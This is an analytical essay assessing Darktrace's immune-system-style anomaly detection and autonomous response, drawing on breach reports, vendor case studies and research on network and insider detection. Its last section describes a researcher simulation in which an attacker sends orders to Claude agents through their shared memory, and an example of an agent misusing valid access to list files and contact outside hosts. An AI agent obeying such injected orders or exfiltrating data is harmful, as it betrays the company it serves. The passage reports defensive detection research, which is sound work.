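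A wrong intervention corresponds to autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks its own tissue. Because Antigena restricts people to their usual behaviour, its mistakes affect people who have a good reason to do something new. It might block the first transfer to a new supplier, or stop engineers from moving a database out of a flooded building. C could be very large in the second case. The method is also weak against an attacker who uses only the connections a device normally makes, because Antigena leaves those open.

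Gustafsson told the CBI that "every second of every day somewhere" the software was responding to an attack in progress. That shows how often it intervenes, but mistaken blocks would be counted too. Estimating the harm from its mistakes would require knowing how many legitimate actions it stopped and for how long.

### Who can overrule it?

Darktrace let wary customers start by using Antigena only outside office hours. This was sensible because a block at night usually interrupts fewer people, and an attacker has more time before anyone notices. But a trouble-free record at night is weak evidence of how the software will behave during office hours, when far more legitimate work is going on.

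Gustafsson also wanted customers to see why the software had acted. She told Computer Weekly in 2023 that Darktrace hired a games designer early on to build an interface that displayed the separate indicators behind a decision. She called this "showing your working". Such a display can help an analyst spot a mistake, for instance when all the indicators come from a planned software update, but it can also make a wrong decision look convincing.

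In the same interview, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Gustafsson called for a "human failsafe mode" that would let a person take control if AI went wrong. She was speaking about AI in general, and added that people could not afford to outsource their problems to it entirely and lose their skills. This seems to conflict with what she told The Next Web in 2020, that "we can't bring humans to a machine fight". The two are compatible if the software acts first and a person is available to reverse the action. If Antigena blocks a hospital's legitimate data transfer at 2am and nobody is on duty, the transfer may stay blocked until morning.

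The immune system has no outside operator, but it has internal checks. A B cell, the type of immune cell that makes antibodies, may need a second signal from a helper T cell before it can respond, which reduces the risk of an attack on the body itself. Somayaji and colleagues wanted computers to handle most security problems automatically, but did not "necessarily want" them to be as independent as an immune system.

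### Resemblance and performance

The metaphor is useful for explaining why an organisation should expect some attacks to get inside, why it needs several kinds of defence, and why variety is valuable. Gustafsson said that every customer starts with the same software, which then becomes unique to them. An attacker who learns to evade one company's model may therefore fail against another's, just as a germ that defeats one person's immune system may not defeat everybody's. But this kind of diversity mainly protects the population. A species can survive an epidemic that kills many of its members, whereas a company buys the software to protect itself.

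Likeness to an immune system cannot show how many attacks Darktrace's software catches, and the history of computer immune systems gives some reason not to treat it as evidence of performance. Negative selection copied the thymus closely, yet Aickelin and colleagues reported that it ran into scaling problems on real network traffic. Kephart wrote that a mechanism in his field "need not be a correct description of biology; it only has to work". He departed from biology where it suited him, and IBM put parts of his system to practical use. The formulas in Darktrace's anomaly-detection patent come from statistics and would work the same way without the immune-system name.

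## Does it catch new attacks and insiders?

Gustafsson told Masters of Scale that "the vast majority" of attacks are novel. Recent incident data don't support that claim if "novel" means a new way of breaking in. They do support a different argument for her software, that many intruders leave nothing for a signature to match.

### How many attacks are new?

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), from the telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Excluding those caused by errors or by insiders misusing their access, 31% began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, 16% with phishing and 13% with the abuse of login details. Even if all of those flaws had been previously unknown, they would account for fewer than a third of these breaches.

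Many of the flaws attackers used were old. Verizon studied 991 flaws from the US government's list of known exploited flaws and found that attackers targeted nearly half of them almost every day. Four-fifths of these frequently targeted flaws had entered the public register before 2024.

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives similar shares for 2025. Where Mandiant could identify how attackers got in, they had exploited a flaw in 32% of cases, used voice phishing in 11% and used stolen credentials in 9%. The three flaws it saw exploited most often were all zero-days, meaning that attackers exploited them before the maker knew of them or had a fix. But a zero-day doesn't stay new for long. At least four groups probably exploited one of the three, in SAP's NetWeaver software, before SAP issued a patch in April 2025, and six more did so afterwards.

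Gustafsson's claim is easier to defend if "novel" only means that the particular file or message is new. Criminals can alter a malicious program enough to escape an exact signature without changing what it does. Verizon's figures on attackers who used AI to write malware are consistent with this narrower meaning. Most of that malware used familiar techniques, with a median of 55 existing examples, and under 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

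All these figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and a truly new attack is more likely than an old one to go unnoticed. The data therefore probably understate the share of attacks that are new, though it would take a very large number of unnoticed attacks to make "the vast majority" true.

AI has since made flaws much easier to find. Greig (2026) reported in The Record's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. In those eight months, 141 flaws were both disclosed and exploited, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attributed the rise to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, not to "a flood of new zero-days".

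Other counts agree. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 495 flaws that the security firm VulnCheck had newly listed as exploited. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day the flaws were published, down from 29% in 2025. Attackers were known to have exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help.

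AI has clearly shortened the time defenders have to respond. An AI research agent found a flaw in software made by BeyondTrust, and after its disclosure in early 2026 one group was exploiting it within four days and five more within a week. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw on the government list. Somebody may write a signature during that gap, but software that reacts to what the intruder does next doesn't have to wait for one. This evidence supports Gustafsson's conclusion more than her premise.

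### Old tricks that signatures miss

A criminal who logs in with an employee's password doesn't need a new technique and may not need malware. The login is valid, so it matches no attack signature and gives a firewall no grounds to block it. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it.

Mandiant observed intruders relying on legitimate tools and on functions built into the victim's systems, and concluded that endpoint security based on malware signatures was not enough. In a post introducing the report, *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant advised defenders to adopt detection that flags "deviations from established baselines". That is Gustafsson's method, recommended by a firm that has no stake in Darktrace, although it does sell security services. Intruders' use of legitimate tools is also a better premise for the method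 than hers, because it would hold even if criminals stopped inventing new attacks.

The method still can't flag changes on machines it doesn't monitor. Kutscher described spies who hide on routers and similar equipment, where ordinary monitoring tools don't run, and some stayed for nearly 400 days. If the software is installed while such an intruder is already active, it may also learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

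### Cases from the seller

Darktrace's own cases suggest what its software can do at its best. The fake payment request to McLaren's Zak Brown is the least informative of them, because outsiders can't judge whether a conventional email filter would have caught it too without knowing how the software detected it.

Potter (2023), in *Darktrace's Detection of Ransomware & Syssphinx*, gives far more detail. Syssphinx is a criminal group that rewrites its malware to escape detection. In April 2023 it probably attacked a retailer that was trying out Darktrace:

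- At 7.17 on the morning of Sunday 30 April, one of the retailer's central servers began making repeated connections to a suspicious outside address.
- Just after 10 that night, a desktop computer sent the server more than 100 requests of a kind that copies account information.
- An hour later, another server sent out nearly 11 gigabytes.
- Early on Monday, several machines downloaded a legitimate file-copying tool and sent out more. They used a port normally associated with encrypted web traffic, but with a different protocol, which Darktrace's software recognised as unusual.

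The software linked 44 events on 18 devices into a single incident. It had recorded the first suspicious connections almost 16 hours before the first large transfer, even though the group had rewritten its malware. But the attackers still took almost 61 gigabytes, and the retailer asked Darktrace's analysts for help only after somebody had encrypted its server and backups.

Potter fairly points out that the trial didn't cover the encrypted machines and that the retailer had not let the software act by itself. But his view that autonomous response could have stopped the theft is a prediction, and the case better supports Gustafsson's remark that customers don't need "another alarm bell". Potter also acknowledges that the intrusion may have begun before the trial.

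The employee case comes from Darktrace's *Detecting Insider Threats Without Rules* (2017). A device at a large manufacturer opened a remote-desktop connection, which lets one computer control another, to an outside machine that no other device on the network had contacted. The firewall was meant to block remote-desktop connections but recognized them only by port number, and this one used a different port. Darktrace's software blocked the device's outgoing traffic for ten minutes. The company then found that an employee had plugged in a personal computer and was trying to send intellectual property abroad. The outside machine was associated with a competitor.

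The software worked here, and people acted on what it found, but this was not a very hard case. The device had joined the network that same day, so it had no pattern of life of its own to depart from, and a firewall that recognised the protocol instead of the port could have blocked the connection. In the log, 0.19 megabytes went out and 3.77 came in. That doesn't rule out theft, since a valuable document can be small, but the traffic alone didn't reveal it. People discovered the theft by investigating the strange connection that the software had found.

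Darktrace was more careful in a November 2026 post, *PHP Vulnerabilities, ARTEX and the Growing Role of AI in Cyber Attacks*. On 13 October its software had recorded 65 failed logins from one address in about 20 minutes. Eight days later Microsoft linked that address to a campaign by a Chinese state-aligned group using an AI attack system called ARTEX. Darktrace said its records did not prove a successful break-in or even the use of ARTEX. The post mentions no alarm at the time, and a simple rule that counts failed logins could have raised one.

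Darktrace chose all these cases. With so many customers, it would have had impressive successes to publish even if its software missed most attacks. The accounts omit how many attacks the software missed and how many harmless events looked just as odd. To get those numbers, an independent tester would have to run a known set of attacks on a working network, count the detections, misses and false alarms, and repeat the test with a conventional product.

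In January 2023 the short-seller Quintessential Capital Management, which stood to gain if Darktrace's share price fell, published the best-known outside criticism of the company. The report mainly attacked Darktrace's accounts and sales practices, which don't show how well its software detects new attacks or insiders.

### From the laboratory to the office

There are general reasons to want a test on a working network. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that researchers had published a great deal on using machine learning to find network anomalies, yet hardly anyone used it in practice. They thought the task was harder than those at which machine learning does well, for several reasons:

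1. Learning algorithms are best at recognising things that resemble their training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to find things that don't.
2. Errors are expensive. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be a disaster.
3. Ordinary network traffic varies enormously, so harmless oddities are common.
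4. An alert that something is abnormal leaves the analyst to work out what it means.
5. Realistic test data are scarce, because companies rarely share their traffic.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-understood threat and to find out why a detector flags what it does. They did not conclude that the method can't work.

Later experiments support their worry about testing. In *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) trained classifiers on four collections of network traffic. The classifiers were nearly perfect when the test traffic came from the same collection as the training traffic, but on a different collection most did about as well as guessing. This counts only partly against Darktrace, whose software learns each customer's network afresh instead of carrying a classifier from one to the next, and it is a decent argument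 for learning locally. But it also means that a good result on one network, including those in Darktrace's cases, is weak evidence about another.

Darktrace has overcome one of the problems Sommer and Paxson described, since thousands of organisations have paid to use its software on real networks. It has also tried to reduce the burden on analysts. In the Darktrace post *Microsoft Perception, Agentic Insiders and the Role of Behavioral Security*, Regan (2026) wrote that the software reduces a large company's billions of signals to as few as 20 incidents that deserve a person's attention. Analysts can manage 20 incidents, but whether that is a good result depends on how many real attacks the software discarded, and Regan gives no figure for that.

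### People who belong there

When an employee misuses their own login, their behaviour is almost the only evidence on the network. They might copy an unusual amount of data, copy it at an odd hour, send it somewhere unusual or open files they never used to open.

Some insiders will show none of these signs. A sales manager who exports the client list every Friday can keep a copy one week without doing anything unusual. Darktrace's 2016 white paper warned that outside attackers learn to blend in with real users, which is easier for an employee, who already is one.

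The malicious insiders in Mandiant's data are even harder to catch. They accounted for 6% of its intrusions, and most were North Korean IT workers hired by foreign companies under false identities. The software learns such a worker's habits as normal from the first day, so it has no earlier, honest behavior to compare them with. Comparing the worker with colleagues in similar jobs may help, but not if the impostor does the job much as they do. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days to discover these cases, compared with 14 days for intrusions of all kinds.

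Researchers often test insider detection on a dataset from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT division, which simulates records of employees' logins, emails, web visits and file copying. *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats Using Unsupervised Ensembles* (Le and Zincir-Heywood, 2021) combined several unsupervised methods and ranked the records by how abnormal they looked. Analysts who checked only the top 0.1% would have found 60% of the malicious insiders. To find all of them, they would have had to check up to 5%. If each record covered one person's day at a company of 1,000 people, analysts would check one record a day at 0.1% and up to fifty at 5%.

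Those are good results for software that had no labelled examples of theft. But the data are synthetic, and the dataset's designers wrote the insiders' crimes as changes in behaviour. In one scenario, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive starts doing both, uploads data to a leak site and soon leaves the company. In another, an employee looks for a new job and then copies far more to a thumb drive than before. A method that looks for change should do well on these, so the sales manager with the Friday export would be a better test.

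Honest mistakes are a different problem because they can become normal. Gustafsson said she had never predicted that employees would upload company data to outside AI services. Verizon found that the share of employees who regularly used AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. The first person in an office to paste source code into a chatbot is an anomaly, but once half the office does it, a model that keeps updating may treat it as normal, even though the risk to the company has grown. At that point, a plain rule against such uploads would be more useful.

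### AI agents as insiders

In November 2026 Microsoft made its Perception security system generally available and said, "Agents are the new insiders." Regan welcomed this on Darktrace's behalf. She gives the example of an AI agent that normally reads sales records during American business hours, then one day starts listing the company's shared files and opening unusual connections to the outside. Each step may use valid access and approved tools, so checks on the agent's identity and permissions can all pass, and only a comparison with its usual behaviour would raise the alarm.

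In a controlled simulation, Darktrace's researchers assumed an attacker was already inside a company, then used the shared memory of its Claude agents to send them orders from outside. They detected the agents' activity by linking the programs the agents started to the traffic those programs produced, and by looking for departures from expected behaviour. The researchers designed the attack themselves, and Darktrace does not claim to have seen this technique in a real attack.

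An agent may not have stable normal behaviour for the security software to learn. One that only matches invoices to orders may be easier to model than any employee, because it repeats a few operations thousands of times. A general-purpose agent that gets a different assignment every hour is much harder to model. Its behaviour can also change overnight, when its owner rewrites the instructions or the supplier replaces the underlying model. If a company runs hundreds of copies, they will all change at once. The security software must then either raise hundreds of alarms or quickly accept the new behaviour, along with any fault in it.

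Comparing an agent's actions with its assigned task, instead of its past behavior, would avoid some of this. Regan describes a Microsoft feature, still in preview, that checks whether an agent's actions are drifting from the intent of its task. Somebody has to describe the task to the software and keep that description up to date, which is closer to writing rules than to learning a pattern of life.
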